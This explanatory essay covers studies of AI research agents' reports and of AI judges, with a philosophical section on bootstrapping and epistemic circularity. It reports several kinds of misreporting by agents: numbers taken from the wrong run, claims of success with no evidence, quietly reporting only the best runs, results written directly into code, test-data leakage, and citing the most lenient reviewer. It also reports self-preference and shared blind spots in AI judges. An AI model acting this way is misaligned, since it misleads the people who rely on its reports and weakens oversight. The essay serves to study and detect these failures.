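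When Lee and colleagues compared different runs by the same agent, running longer did not seem to make its reports more or less accurate. The agents that ran longest had some of the lowest integrity scores, but this was because the slower agents were also weaker.

### Real numbers in the wrong place

Alfaqeeh and colleagues traced individual numbers to the agents' files to find out whether numbers that contradict the evidence are more often invented or real results that belong somewhere else. They took 256 numbers from 18 of the submissions and excluded 45 that were not results, such as settings. They found the right source for 158 of the remaining 211. Another 47 appeared in the files only as something else, such as the result of a different experiment, and six did not appear at all.

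Alfaqeeh and colleagues deliberately sampled many numbers that an automatic checker had approved. After correcting for this, they estimate that 81% of the unsupported numbers were in the agent's files but belonged to a different experiment, measure or run. The same correction suggests that roughly a quarter to a third of the results in the papers did not have the right source.

Some of the errors made a method look better than it was. One paper reported a fidelity (a measure of accuracy in quantum computing) of 0.9992 for a new method, but that number came from the run the method was supposed to improve on. Other errors were mix-ups. A paper gave 0.045 as the error of its proposed method, but in the files this number was a standard deviation (a measure of how much results vary) from a different experiment.

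Some of the six numbers that did not appear in the files came from earlier publications, and the agent had apparently calculated others while writing and never saved them. Alfaqeeh and colleagues could not use the files alone to classify any of the six as fabricated.

### Why searching for a number is not enough

The obvious way to check a reported number is to search for it in the agent's files, but this does not catch misattribution. In the example of the memory design, suppose that the files contain these two results:

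| File | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Old design | 0.846 |
| New design | 0.812 |

The paper reports that the new design reached 84.6%. A checker searching for 0.846 would find the number and approve the claim, even though the new design did worse than the old one. To catch the error, the checker needs the number's provenance, a record of which run produced it.

In Alfaqeeh and colleagues' labelled samples, a plain search of the agent's files found matches for 87% to 95% of the unsupported numbers. When they changed the last digits of reported numbers to make them certainly wrong, the search still found matches for 88%. An agent's files contain so many numbers that almost any value will appear in them. If a folder held 5,000 results, each equally likely to be any of 1,000 three-digit values, the chance that it contained a given value would be over 99%.

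This is also a reason for caution about the 81% figure. If most wrong numbers match something in the files by chance, many invented numbers would also match and be counted as misattributed instead of missing. For instance, one paper's ratio of 1.57 matched only a timer reading of 1.57 seconds. Alfaqeeh and colleagues say that only a few matches were with unrelated entries like this, and that most were with closely related results, such as a single run reported as the average of several. Those matches are less likely to be coincidences. The evidence therefore suggests that misattribution is common, but it probably cannot establish the exact share of unsupported numbers that agents invented.

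The matches are also weak evidence of intent. An agent could put the old design's score in the new design's row because it lost track of its runs, or to make its method look good.

### Tracing a number to its run

Alfaqeeh and colleagues built a checker that compares the words around a number in the paper with the labels attached to the same number in the files. It first finds every entry that rounds to the reported value and ignores large blocks of raw data. It then gives each remaining entry a score:

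score = shared words / √(words around the claim × distinct words in the claim and label together)

Suppose a claim has 16 meaningful words around it and a label in the files has five. If they share three words, there are 18 distinct words in total, and the score is 3/√(16 × 18), or about 0.18. If they share only one, the score is about 0.06. The checker requires at least 0.12.

A high score can still be a coincidence, so the checker repeats the procedure with up to ten slightly altered values. For a reported 0.4583, these range from 0.4573 to 0.4593. The checker certifies the number only if it scores higher than every altered value.

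One paper reported an entropy (here a measure of entanglement in a quantum system) of 0.8749 bits. The checker found an entry of 0.87487 labeled "half_chain_entropy_bits" and certified the number. Another paper reported a result of 0.1000, which appeared 24 times in the files, but the checker did not certify it because the best match was a training setting with a score of 0.11. The human labels matched the checker's decisions in both cases.

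The checker certified 85 of the 211 results, and 78 of these (92%) had the right source. Alfaqeeh and colleagues fixed the checker's rules before labelling any numbers, so they could not have adjusted the rules to fit the labels. Two members of the team did the labelling and agreed on 45 of the 48 numbers they both labelled, but independent judges might have decided some cases differently. Certification also shows only that a number came from the right run, so the experiment itself may still be flawed.

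### Why "not verified" does not mean "false"

The checker certifies only about a quarter of the results in a typical paper, and the lack of a certificate is weak evidence that a result has the wrong source. Of the 126 results in the sample that it did not certify, 80 (63%) had the right source, compared with 75% of all labelled results and 92% of certified ones.

The checker misses correct numbers for ordinary reasons. When a sentence reports several results, many of its words are irrelevant to any given one, which lowers the score. In a large table of similar results, an altered value may match a neighbouring entry just as well as the true value matches its own. Sometimes the agent has given the right entry a vague label.

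A language model can verify more results than the checker, but it also approves more results that lack the right source, which the checker is meant to prevent. Alfaqeeh and colleagues gave Claude Opus 5.5 the same extracts that the human labellers had seen. It approved 95% of the results that had the right source, but also 19 of the 53 that didn't. The checker approved seven of those 53. Among results not used to tune either method, both approved 52, of which 51 had the right source. The checker can therefore settle some results, and a model can help people decide which of the others to look at first.

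Alfaqeeh and colleagues also ran the checker on 99 of the 135 submissions. It certified 76% of the numbers for GPT-6-Astra and 63% for GPT-5.6-Sol, but only 8% to 17% for each of the other agents. The GPT-6-Astra figure is based on just four papers, with 113 numbers in total. The result for Claude Opus 5.5 is puzzling because the AI judge rated its integrity almost as highly as GPT-5.6-Sol's, but the checker certified only 14% of its numbers. The judge had only about two questions per paper about where numbers came from, so it may have checked the main results and missed problems elsewhere. But some of the uncertified numbers were correct, and nobody has yet traced enough of them to explain the disagreement.

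### Right numbers from a different method

A paper can also report a number from the right run but misdescribe what that run did. Shen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Text*, compared reports with code in 188 projects by AutoSOTA, an automated research system that published both. They could not properly check 92, mostly because data or trained models were unavailable. Among the other 96, they found 28 with at least one mismatch. In ten, the code differed substantially from the method described, and in seven, the agent had let test data or answers leak into its work. One project had results written directly into the code. They found no invented datasets.

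The reported scores could be reproduced in 33 of the 96 projects, but in eight of those 33, the report did not match the code. One project's report attributed a drop in error from 0.1829 to 0.1539 to one statistical technique, but the code used another. Rerunning the code would not expose this kind of mistake, because it could produce the same number even if the report credited the wrong technique.

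The remaining projects did not necessarily contain false numbers. In one case, Shen and colleagues' automated auditor could run only part of the procedure because the file that should have contained the trained model was a web page. The auditor got 30.66 on a measure of image quality instead of the reported 32.24, and it recorded the test as blocked rather than as a contradiction.

Here, 29% of the projects that could be checked had mismatches, compared with 67% of papers in *Into the Unknown*. But the tasks and standards were different, and the excluded AutoSOTA projects may have been worse or better than the rest.

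### Claims of success without evidence

Some earlier work suggests that agents invent results much more often. MLR-Bench, a 2025 benchmark, asked agents to propose machine-learning ideas and write papers about them. According to Lee and colleagues, MLR-Bench reported fabricated or invalidated results in roughly 80% of the tasks given to coding agents. This figure does not show how often agents invented results, because it also counts real experiments that went wrong.

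In *Evidence-Bound Autonomous Research (EviBound)*, Chen (2025) gave a system running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet eight small computing tasks, such as training an image model. One version of the system had instructions to reflect on and criticise its own work, but nothing outside it checked the results. That version reported success on all eight tasks but had verifiable evidence for none of them.

Some of the eight successes may still have been real, because this version of the system did not have to keep records of its runs and could have completed a task yet failed Chen's test. A second version, which used the same model but had to keep records, passed on five or six of the eight tasks (Chen's tables are inconsistent), so the model could evidently do most of the work. Chen's full system also checked before each run that the agent had specified what evidence it would produce. It verified seven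 successes and blocked the eighth task because the agent had filled in a placeholder instead of a real value.

An agent may keep records in one run and not in the next, so repeating the tasks could give a different count. Chen argues that one run of each task is enough because a record either exists or does not. Each task took only a few minutes, and much stronger models have since appeared. The result is therefore weak evidence about how often agents invent successes, but it shows that an agent can report success on every task without keeping anything that would let a reader confirm it.

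### Reporting only the best runs

A paper can also mislead when every number in it is real. In InnovationEval, the research group Epoch AI asked agents to develop a training method as good as one from a recent paper that the models had not seen. In that method, a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. Owen and Bye (2026) report in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* that the best attempts achieved only 15% of the human method's gains, and they subtitled their summary "Not yet, but it will claim otherwise".

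Alfaqeeh and colleagues discuss an evaluation in which AI agents ran many nearly identical training runs and submitted the best result for each dataset. The agents disclosed this only in passing or not at all. Little of the claimed improvement remained after the evaluators corrected for this selection.

An agent can make a method look better than it is by choosing which run to report. Suppose a new method is no better than the old one, but its score varies from run to run with a standard deviation of one point. The best of ten runs will be about 1.5 points above the true average. That score comes from a real run of the right method, so a provenance checker could certify it. To find the problem, a reader needs to know how many runs there were and how the agent chose among them.

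The agents' records showed that they knew they had selected the best run, which makes an oversight less likely. This does not prove that they meant to mislead anyone, since an agent could have treated the selection as a normal part of the task. In a milder case of favourable reporting, the agents in the shadow evaluations cited the most lenient of their AI reviewers in their final reports, according to R&D World's *AI agents with $3,000 budget flunk open-ended AI research assignment*.

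It is unclear how common selective reporting is. In *Into the Unknown*, papers failed only 5% of the items about it, and InnovationEval covered just one research problem. Agents that have to maximize a score may have more reason to report runs selectively than agents with an exploratory question. The judge may also have missed some cases, because missing runs are harder to notice than a number that contradicts the logs.

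### Leaving things out

Omissions are hard to count because a paper that leaves out a failed step may contain no false sentence for a checker to test. The closest figure for *Into the Unknown* comes from Alfaqeeh and colleagues, who found that papers failed 32% of the items on disclosing what the agents had held fixed in their experiments, but this does not measure how often agents fail to report failed steps.

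Agents sometimes report their failures openly. In one *Into the Unknown* run, GPT-5.6-Sol found that its method beat the existing one on part of the data but did worse when fitted to all of it. The method also missed its main target and performed worse on three other materials. The agent acknowledged these problems and wrote its paper around them. Lee and colleagues criticise it for giving up instead of looking for a better method, but a reader would have known that the method had fallen short. Users can ask agents for such disclosure, but they still need the logs to find out whether the agent has left anything out.

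## Can a source establish its own reliability?

Logs let a reader compare an agent's report with something other than the agent's statements. Without logs, a reader may have only the agent's assurance that the report is accurate, and that assurance is weak evidence if the agent's reliability is in doubt. Philosophers have long faced the same problem in asking how people can know that their eyes and memories are reliable.

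### Checking perception by looking

Alston (1986), in *Epistemic Circularity*, asks how anyone could show that perception is reliable, meaning that it generally produces true beliefs in the situations people normally encounter. The simplest way is to check its record. One person looks out of a window and believes there is a goldfinch outside, and a second person looks and sees it too. Suppose that after many such checks, 97% of the beliefs turn out to be true. This seems to show that perception is reliable.

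The argument doesn't include its conclusion among its premises, but the checkers know those premises only through perception, so in trusting them they already treat perception as reliable. Alston calls this epistemic circularity. Using a camera doesn't remove it, because someone has to look at the photograph. The success of predictions based on perception doesn't remove it either, because people have to look to find out whether the predictions came true.

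Alston calls a source of belief "basic" if every otherwise convincing argument for its reliability has to use premises from that source. He finds it plausible that perception, memory, introspection and reasoning are all basic, though he does not claim to have proved it.

Even so, he argues that a circular argument can justify its conclusion, that is, give someone good enough grounds to believe it. On his view, a person who seems to see a tree, and has no reason to think otherwise, is justified in believing there is a tree without first showing that eyesight is reliable. The premises therefore have support of their own, which they can pass on to the conclusion.

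Alston defends this view by arguing that if seeing a tree were not enough to justify believing it is there, a person would also need a justified belief that seeing is reliable. By the same reasoning, seeing plus that belief would not be enough without another justified belief that the combination is reliable, and so on without end. If the demand for further beliefs has to stop somewhere, he sees no reason not to accept that seeing the tree is enough.

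A circular argument cannot persuade someone who truly doubts perception, because that person would reject its premises. It can only lead people who already rely on their eyes in practice to accept explicitly that their eyes are reliable. People also cannot justify all their beliefs at once, because anyone who keeps asking what supports each premise soon comes back to the claim that needed support. Alston never became entirely comfortable with circular arguments and, according to an essay in *Selected Papers in Honor of William P. Alston* (2016), continued to think that they could not give beliefs about basic sources everything one might want.

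### The fuel gauge

In 2000 the philosopher Jonathan Vogel published an example that makes this kind of circularity look much worse. His target was reliabilism, which in its simplest form holds that a belief is justified exactly when a reliable process produced it. Titelbaum, in *Tell Me You Love Me*, goes through the example step by step. A driver called Roxanne has a fuel gauge that is in fact reliable, but she has no evidence about whether it is. She never checks the tank in any other way. One day she looks at the gauge and reasons as follows:

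1. The gauge reads "full".
2. The tank is full.
3. So the gauge's reading matches the contents of the tank.

On another day the gauge reads "half", and she concludes that the tank is half full and that the gauge is right again. After many days she has a perfect record of matches and infers that the gauge is reliable. Philosophers call this bootstrapping, after the impossible feat of lifting yourself by your own bootstraps.

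Every step seems justified under reliabilism. Roxanne's eyesight is reliable, so she is justified in believing that the gauge reads "full". The gauge is reliable, so she is justified in believing that the tank is full. The third step seems the safest because it only combines these two beliefs, but it uses the reading to check itself. Each day Roxanne has one piece of information, the position of the needle, and she uses it twice, as evidence of what the gauge reads and as evidence of how full the tank is.

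The result is unacceptable because after ten days she would count ten matches out of ten whether or not the gauge worked. The record therefore has a likelihood ratio of 1 and should not change her opinion. Comparing the gauge with a dipstick each day would test whether it worked. If a broken gauge pointed at random to one of five marks, it would agree with the dipstick on all ten days with a probability of (1/5)¹⁰, or about one in ten million.

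Titelbaum shows that the problem with Roxanne's reasoning remains even when she doesn't generalize from a limited number of days. In one variation, she already knows that the gauge is either reliable or never right, so a single reading lets her deduce that it is reliable. This deduction relies only on the principle that whatever follows from justified beliefs is itself justified, which philosophers call closure.

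Bondy argues in *Epistemic Circularity and Transmission Failure* that the premises of a circular argument do not pass their justification on to the conclusion, even when the conclusion follows from them. On this account, Roxanne could be justified in believing the tank is full, but that belief could not help show that the gauge is right.

### Easy knowledge

According to Titelbaum, Stewart Cohen argued in 2002 that bootstrapping threatens reliabilism and every other theory on which a source can justify a person's belief before that person has any justification for thinking the source reliable. Alston's account of perception is one such theory.

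*First Reflections on the Problem of Easy Knowledge* (McBride, 2017) describes a simpler example that Cohen also gave. Cohen's son wants a red table for his room. In the shop they find one that looks red, but the boy worries that it might be a white table under red lights. Cohen reasons that the table looks red, so it is red, and therefore it is not a white table under red lights. He seems to have answered his son's worry without checking the lights. The problem of easy knowledge is that this kind of reasoning seems to give us knowledge without the work it ought to take.

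One could avoid this problem by insisting that a source gives people knowledge only if they already know that it is reliable. But then perception could never give anyone knowledge, since people would need perception to find out that it was reliable. Cohen's solutions, as Markie (2005) describes them in *Easy knowledge*, distinguish the unreflective knowledge that an animal might have from reflective knowledge. Philosophers still disagree about the answer. *Easy Knowledge Revisited* (2025) says that using a method to certify itself seems deeply wrong, but that if the method is a good one, it is hard to see why it shouldn't be able to certify itself.

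### Is some circularity acceptable?

One reason to tolerate circularity in the case of perception is that people have no alternative. That reason does not apply to the gauge, because Roxanne could use a dipstick. Alston's defence relies instead on the claim that premises can have support before anyone has shown that their source is reliable. A reliabilist can say the same of beliefs based on the gauge, so anyone who accepts Alston's defence needs a reason other than the availability of a dipstick to reject Roxanne's argument. Alston himself claims only that an argument can succeed despite being circular.

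Alston's goldfinch example suggests a reason. When a second person checks the first person's sighting, the two can disagree, and in Alston's imagined sample 3% of the beliefs turn out to be false. Perception can therefore expose some of its own mistakes, whereas Roxanne's method can only give the gauge a score of 100%. A determined sceptic could reply that two observers who agree might both be wrong in the same way, but comparing their sightings is still more of a test than Roxanne's.

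Michael Bergmann instead distinguishes malignant from benign circularity. Circularity is malignant when people use a source to settle doubts they have, or should have, about that same source, and benign when no such doubts arise. According to Reed's *Epistemic circularity squared?* (2006), Bergmann concedes that circular support cannot answer people's doubts about their own faculties, but argues that people rarely have such doubts.

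If Roxanne began reading the gauge because she wondered whether it worked, Bergmann's distinction correctly rules out her method. The distinction is less helpful if she never wondered. Ten readings are no better as a test when the driver is carefree than when she is worried, so the absence of doubt cannot be what makes evidence good. If Roxanne then sells the car and the buyer doubts that the gauge works, her record cannot resolve that doubt, by Bergmann's own concession. Anyone whose job is to evaluate a source is in the same position as the buyer.

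### Investigations that cannot go badly

Titelbaum offers a different diagnosis, based on the old idea that an investigation can support a claim only if it could also have counted against it. He calls an investigation "no-lose" if it meets three conditions:

- At the start, the investigator has no justification for believing the claim.
- She knows that she will not end up with justification for believing that the claim is false.
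- She knows that if the claim is true, she will end up justified in believing it.

He argues that, apart from a few special cases such as memory loss, no correct theory of justification allows such investigations. If simple reliabilism is true and Roxanne knows it, her investigation meets all three conditions. She knows in advance that she will record a match every day, and that if the gauge is reliable, the matches will justify her belief that it is.

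Titelbaum also tells a story about a king who has heard a rumour that a visiting jester is a ladies' man. The king orders the jester to tell true tales of his romantic conquests if the rumour is true, and to invent convincing ones if it isn't. The jester really is a ladies' man, so everything he tells the king is true. But the king would have heard equally convincing tales if the rumour were false, so the tales give him no reason to believe it.

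Vogel had considered a similar diagnosis and doubted it, because people know that they are conscious through a process that could not give a negative answer yet is surely reliable. Titelbaum replies that a conscious person is already justified in believing that they are conscious, so the first condition does not hold. The reply deals with Vogel's example, but Titelbaum does not claim to have found everything wrong with bootstrapping.

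Theories can avoid no-lose investigations, but each way has a drawback. One way is to give up closure. Another is to say that people may trust basic sources such as perception without having earned the right to. A third is to hold that people can always tell when they lack justification. On this third view, if the gauge were broken, Roxanne could tell that her readings were not justifying her beliefs and take this as a sign of the fault. Reliabilists usually reject this view because they think justification can depend on facts people cannot detect, such as whether a gauge works.

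Douven and Kelp (2013), in *Proper bootstrapping*, argue instead that fairly modest restrictions on this kind of reasoning are enough to save reliabilism from the example. The dispute is mainly about which theory of justification to revise. There is much wider agreement that Roxanne's readings do not properly test the gauge.

A test is informative only if a bad result is more likely when the claim is false than when it is true. It is not enough that a bad result is possible. Suppose Roxanne also tosses a coin each morning and decides to call the gauge broken if she ever gets ten tails in a row. She could now conclude that the gauge is broken, but her investigation would be just as worthless, because a broken gauge does not make tails more likely.

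### When self-assessment is informative

A source's statements about itself can help show whether it is reliable. *Is Epistemic Circularity Bad?* contrasts three cases. It would be foolish to use a crystal ball to confirm its own reliability, and dogmatic to call a witness reliable just because he says so. But a witness's long, detailed account gives a critical listener material for judging his reliability.

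Such an account can be checked for contradictions, and even the gauge's readings can conflict. If the car stands in a locked garage overnight, and the gauge reads "full" in the evening and "half" in the morning, then either a reading is wrong or fuel has leaked. Titelbaum has to exclude such clues from his version of the case, so he supposes that Roxanne's brother drives the car or adds some fuel every day. Consistency is usually weaker evidence than contradiction, because a gauge stuck at "full" also gives consistent readings.

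An admission of a fault can also be much more informative than a claim that nothing is wrong. Suppose a gauge has an even chance of working, and its warning light comes on in 60% of broken gauges and 1% of working ones (the numbers are invented). If the light comes on, the probability that the gauge is broken rises from 50% to about 98%. If it stays off, the probability that the gauge works rises only to about 71%, because the light misses 40% of faults.

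These calculations depend on knowing how often the light is wrong. The light itself cannot provide that information, so someone has to test such lights on gauges already known to be working or broken. If the light also came on in half of all working gauges, an alarm would mean very little. Similarly, when people habitually apologize for their work, their apologies reveal little about any particular piece of it. An admission is most useful when it is specific enough to check, such as "I did not test the second half of the data."

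### How laypeople can judge experts

A source's past statements are especially valuable if somebody has checked them by other means. Goldman (2001), *Experts*, asks how people with no knowledge of a subject can decide which of two disagreeing experts to trust. It considers five kinds of evidence, including this one, all of which can mislead.

| Evidence | Why it can mislead |
|---|---|
| The experts' arguments | A layperson often cannot judge the premises or whether they support the conclusion. |
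| Agreement from other experts | The others may have taken their opinion from the same source. |
| Ratings and qualifications | These depend on the judgement of the experts who award them. |
| Interests and biases | A whole field may share the same bias. |
| Past record | A layperson often has no way to find it. |

Laypeople can learn something from a debate even if they cannot follow all of it. Goldman thinks it is some sign of greater expertise when one expert answers every objection and the other does not. But he warns against relying on how quickly and smoothly someone replies, because skilled debaters and well-coached witnesses can seem better informed than they are.

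Evidence about interests is often easier to obtain. Goldman cites a study of published reports on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of the studies sponsored by nonprofits reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. Bias may not explain the whole difference, since companies may have paid for studies of drugs that already looked promising. But the difference gives readers a reason to be more cautious about favourable conclusions in company-sponsored studies.

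Goldman's analysis of agreement shows when a second opinion adds anything. Suppose that an expert X believes a claim, and then a second expert, Y, agrees. The likelihood ratio for the two opinions together is

[P(X believes it, if true) / P(X believes it, if false)] × [P(Y agrees with X, if true) / P(Y agrees with X, if false)]

If X is a guru and Y is a devoted follower who always agrees, both probabilities in the second bracket are 1, so Y's opinion adds nothing to X's. The same is true if Y accepts only 70% of X's opinions but is no more likely to accept the true ones than the false ones, because the second bracket is then 0.7/0.7, which is still 1. Goldman calls such a person a "non-discriminating reflector", and even a thousand of them would add nothing to X's opinion.

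Y's agreement with X is evidence only if Y is less likely to agree when X is wrong than when X is right. Suppose X's opinion has already raised the probability of a claim to 80%. If Y agrees with X in 90% of cases when X is right and 30% when X is wrong, Y's agreement multiplies the odds by three and raises the probability to about 92%. Y could distinguish these cases by running a separate experiment, or by studying X's reasons and looking for objections that X missed. Y can therefore learn from X and still provide useful evidence.

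Goldman thinks that experts' past records may be the best evidence of their reliability. Laypeople can use these records even in a field they don't understand, because a question that only experts can answer today may be one that anybody can answer later. In 2001, only an astronomer could say whether there would be an eclipse in Santa Fe on a particular day in 2130, but on that day anyone in the city will be able to look up and see. Likewise, someone who knows nothing about engines can see whether a car starts after a mechanic has repaired it. If an expert repeatedly gives correct answers to questions with many possible answers, luck is an unlikely explanation.

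Such checks are not always possible. A juror, for instance, cannot leave the courtroom to investigate an expert witness's past. But once people have checked a few experts, those experts can help identify others. Similarly, once Roxanne has compared enough gauge readings with a dipstick, she can trust the gauge without dipping the tank every time. Scored forecasts can give an AI system a similar track record.

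### A model asked about its own design

Suppose a language model designs a memory component, and someone asks it whether the design works. If the model would say "yes" whether or not the design worked, its answer is no better evidence than Roxanne's record, however many times it is asked. Asking another copy of the model helps only if that copy is more likely to approve designs that work than designs that don't, and copies may well share the mistake that spoiled the design. A "yes" is stronger evidence if the model has often rejected its own designs and tests showed that the rejected ones were worse. The model can also help by naming a possible fault, such as losing the earliest entries once storage is full. An engineer can then build the component, fill its storage and check whether it still returns the first entry.

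## Can AI systems judge AI work?

People can ask a different model to judge AI work instead of a copy of the model that wrote it. They already use AI judges to grade chatbot answers, programs, research papers and applications for funding. How far a grade can be trusted depends on what the judge could see and which mistakes it tends to miss.

### How AI judges work

An AI judge can pick the better of two texts without having to decide what a score like 7 out of 10 means. But its choice can depend on which text comes first, as Alfaqeeh and colleagues note in their review of earlier work. Evaluators can detect this by asking again with the order reversed.

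A rubric divides the judgement into smaller questions. In *Into the Unknown*, the benchmark of 15 open scientific problems, the judge answered about 79 yes-or-no questions per paper, such as whether the reported values came from the agent's recorded results. It had to give a written reason and cite evidence for each answer, so anyone can check the passage or file behind a verdict.

That judge was an agent that could open the files. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) describes similar reviewers for papers in the *Nature* family of journals. They could read a paper's source files and code, run commands and search the web, but not the publisher's sites, where they might have found the human reviews. Each reviewer made up to five criticisms of a paper and had to support them with quotations.

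A judge with access to the files can still be unreliable, since it may open the wrong file or misread what it opens. In *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, Chen, Wang and Qu (2026) reserve the word "verifier" for a check that comes with a guarantee, such as a program that confirms every step of a formal proof. They call a language model that grades work a judge, because its grades come with no such guarantee. They rank formal verifiers first among ways to evaluate AI output, and a system's unaided assessment of itself last.

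### Why people use AI judges

AI judges are fast. The agents in *Into the Unknown* took 1,943 hours to produce their 135 papers, and Lee and colleagues used AI judges to grade them in 63 hours, or about 28 minutes per paper. A scientist would struggle to answer 79 questions about an unfamiliar project in that time, especially since some project folders held more than 10 gigabytes of files.

AI judges can also be consistent. The judge graded every paper four times and gave the same answer all four times on 90% of the questions. Its overall verdict on integrity varied for only 11 of the 135 papers. But consistent answers can still be wrong, because a judge that cannot recognise a certain kind of mistake will miss it every time.

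The best argument for AI judges is that they often agree with people. Alfaqeeh and colleagues cite research in which, on many tasks, AI judges agreed with human preferances about as often as people agreed with one another. But most of this evidence concerns short texts, while auditing a research project means comparing a long paper with many files. People are also an imperfect standard. In the 2024 experiment on misleading answers, hurried raters accepted nearly half of the wrong programs, and a judge that agreed with them perfectly would have accepted the same wrong programs.

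### Favouring one's own work

Self-preference is an AI judge's tendency to rate its own output above equally good output from others. *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, 2024) found that language models could recognise text they had written and tended to prefer it. Two later studies cited by Kaddour and colleagues extended this result. *Beyond the Surface* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) found self-preference even when the judge's own answer was objectively worse. *Play Favorites* (Spiliopoulou and colleagues, 2025) found that judges also favoured output from other models in their own family.

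A judge that gives its own work higher marks is not necessarily biased, because its work may be better. The bias is the part of the difference that quality does not explain:

self-preference = (rating of own work − rating of other work) − (quality of own work − quality of other work)

This formula is hard to apply to essays and proposals because their quality is hard to measure. It is easier to apply to programs, because tests can show which ones work.

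Self-preference could also distort a model's attempts to improve its own writing. Chen, Wang and Qu describe a study of literary translation in which nine models revised drafts. The revisions mainly improved fluency, style and terminology, with smaller and less consistent gains in accuracy, and they made the text more like the reviser's own writing. If the same model then graded the result, it might give a higher mark even though the translation errors remained.

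### Two judges and two sets of patches

Kaddour and colleagues tested for self-preference in their study of software patches. GPT-5.2-Codex and Gemini 3 Pro each estimated the chance that its own patches and the other model's patches would work on 25 tasks.

| Judge | Average forecast for GPT's patches | Average forecast for Gemini's patches |
|---|---|---|
| GPT | 74% | 51% |
| Gemini | 91% | 72% |

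GPT's patches worked on 35% of the full set of 100 tasks, compared with 22% for Gemini's. Both models rated GPT's patches higher, GPT by 23 points and Gemini by 19, so GPT's higher ratings of its own patches are not clear evidence of strong self-preference.

Comparing the two judges gives a rough estimate of self-preference without requiring a measure of patch quality. GPT favoured its own patches by 23 points and Gemini favoured GPT's patches by 19, so the average preference for their own patches is (23 − 19)/2, or 2 points. Most of GPT's apparent bias therefore seems to reflect something about its patches that Gemini also responded to, such as their quality or a convincing style.

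The two models could still have real biases in opposite directions that partly offset each other in the average. If the true difference in quality was 13 points, as in the full set, then GPT overrated its own patches by 10 points and Gemini underrated its own by 6. With only 25 tasks, neither estimate is precise.

Self-preference cannot explain the overconfidence in this study. The lowest average forecast in the table is 51%, which GPT gave to patches by Gemini, a rival model. Gemini's patches worked 22% of the time in the full set. A judge that treated all models alike could still greatly overestimate how often their patches work.

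### Missing the same flaws

A judge can be completely impartial and still miss the author's mistakes because it makes the same ones. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 30 of every 100 designs are flawed and that a checker accepts every sound design. If it also misses some of the flaws, then the share of accepted designs that are flawed is

fm / (fm + 1 − f)

where f is the share of all designs that are flawed and m is the share of flaws that the checker misses.

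| Checker | Flawed designs accepted | All designs accepted | Flawed share of accepted designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30 | 100 | 30% |
| Misses 20% of flaws | 6 | 76 | 8% |
| Shares the author's blind spots and misses 80% | 24 | 94 | 26% |

The last checker is hardly better than none. It would accept the same flaws in a stranger's design, so it doesn't favour the author. In the last row, 94% of the designs passed, so someone who looked only at approval rates might conclude that those designs were the best.

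Self-preference and shared error need different remedies. Rewriting all the texts in one style may prevent a judge from recognising its own work, but it won't help the judge detect a flaw it doesn't understand. Running the design on a suitable test can expose the flaw regardless of who wrote the design or how the judge rated it. Self-preference mainly distorts comparisons between systems, because it gives one of them an unfair advantage, while shared error can make every system look better than it is.

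The two can be hard to tell apart in practice. If a judge accepts a wrong answer because it would have given the same one, it overrates its own model without recognising the author.

Kaddour and colleagues' results suggest how often real judges miss flaws. In ordinary reviews, the models gave failing patches at least a 70% chance of success in 72% of cases. If a company accepted every patch with such a forecast, its reviewer would miss flaws nearly as often as the worst one in the table. When the models had to look for bugs first, the 72% figure fell to 45%. But their forecasts for working patches also fell, so the company would probably have rejected more good patches.

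AI systems may also gain little from reviewing their own work without new information. Chen, Wang and Qu cite a study by Huang and colleagues, who found that language models largely could not correct their own reasoning without outside feedback and sometimes made it worse. Most newer systems therefore give the model such feedback, for example the result of running its program.

Using a different model as the judge helps only if that model is good enough. According to Alfaqeeh and colleagues, T. E. Song found in *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026) that a different model can catch errors missed by a copy of the model that wrote the work, but that the reviewer's ability matters as much as its independence. In the invented example, an outside model so weak that it missed 90% of the flaws would be a worse checker than the copy.

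### How often models err together

Different models are less independent than they appear. The studies of shared errors described earlier covered tasks with right or wrong answers. In long projects, models can also share a tendency to expect success.

Kaddour and colleagues found such a tendency when they converted each forecast into a prediction of success or failure. Before any work began, GPT, Gemini and Claude made the same prediction for 87% of the tasks, but only 13% of those shared predictions were correct, so all three models were wrong on about 76% of the tasks. When the models reviewed finished patches for bugs, they agreed on only 44% of the tasks, and 38% of the shared predictions were correct, so all three were wrong on about 27% of the tasks.

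This doesn't prove that the models misunderstood the same tasks in the same way. Gemini's average forecast before the work was 99%, so its forecasts would have matched those of any other optimistic model. Each model was also predicting its own attempts, so a shared prediction had to be right for all three, which is probably why the 13% figure is so low. The two conditions differed in more than the instruction to look for bugs, since the models had seen patches in only one of them.

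The result is still a good reason not to count three approvals as three separate pieces of evidence. Disagreement may be more useful, because a person can use it to decide which cases to examine first. That helps only if the models disagree often enough, and they disagreed on just 13% of the tasks before the work began.

### A judge that was also a contestant

*Into the Unknown* used GPT-6-Astra as its judge, and the same model powered the best-scoring agent. The judge may therefore have favoured papers written by its own model.

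Alfaqeeh and colleagues regraded 30 of the papers with a competitor's model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, using the same questions and scoring rules. Claude passed 12 papers on integrity and GPT passed six. The two models agreed on 22 papers. Of the other eight, Claude passed seven that GPT had failed and failed one that GPT had passed. The table shows the average share of integrity items that each judge marked as failed.

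| Developer of the agent | Papers | GPT-6-Astra as judge | Claude Opus 5.5 as judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 8 | 3.5% | 1.3% |
| Anthropic | 13 | 16.7% | 8.1% |
| Developers of open models | 9 | 27.6% | 23.9% |

Both judges found the fewest faults in papers by OpenAI's agents and the most in papers by the open models, so OpenAI's lead is probably not due only to an OpenAI model grading the papers. The provenance checker, which does not use a language model, also certified the largest shares of numbers for the two OpenAI agents. The exact ranking of the nine agents is still unconfirmed, because the second judge saw only three or four papers from each.

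Claude was more lenient than GPT overall, and the gap in percentage points was largest for Anthropic's agents. This would fit a bias towards its own company, but the variation between groups of agents was not statistically significant. Which group Claude was most lenient towards also depends on how leniency is measured. GPT failed OpenAI's papers on only 3.5% of the items, so Claude's rate could be at most 3.5 points lower. In relative terms, Claude was most lenient towards OpenAI's agents. The rate at which it failed items was 63% lower than GPT's for them, 51% lower for Anthropic's agents and less than 15% lower for the open models.

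GPT may also have been biased, either against Anthropic's agents or in favour of OpenAI's. Comparing two judges can show that they treat the groups differently, but not which of them is fair. The judges also ran in different software and had different access to files, so even a clear difference would not have proved that the models' companies were the cause.

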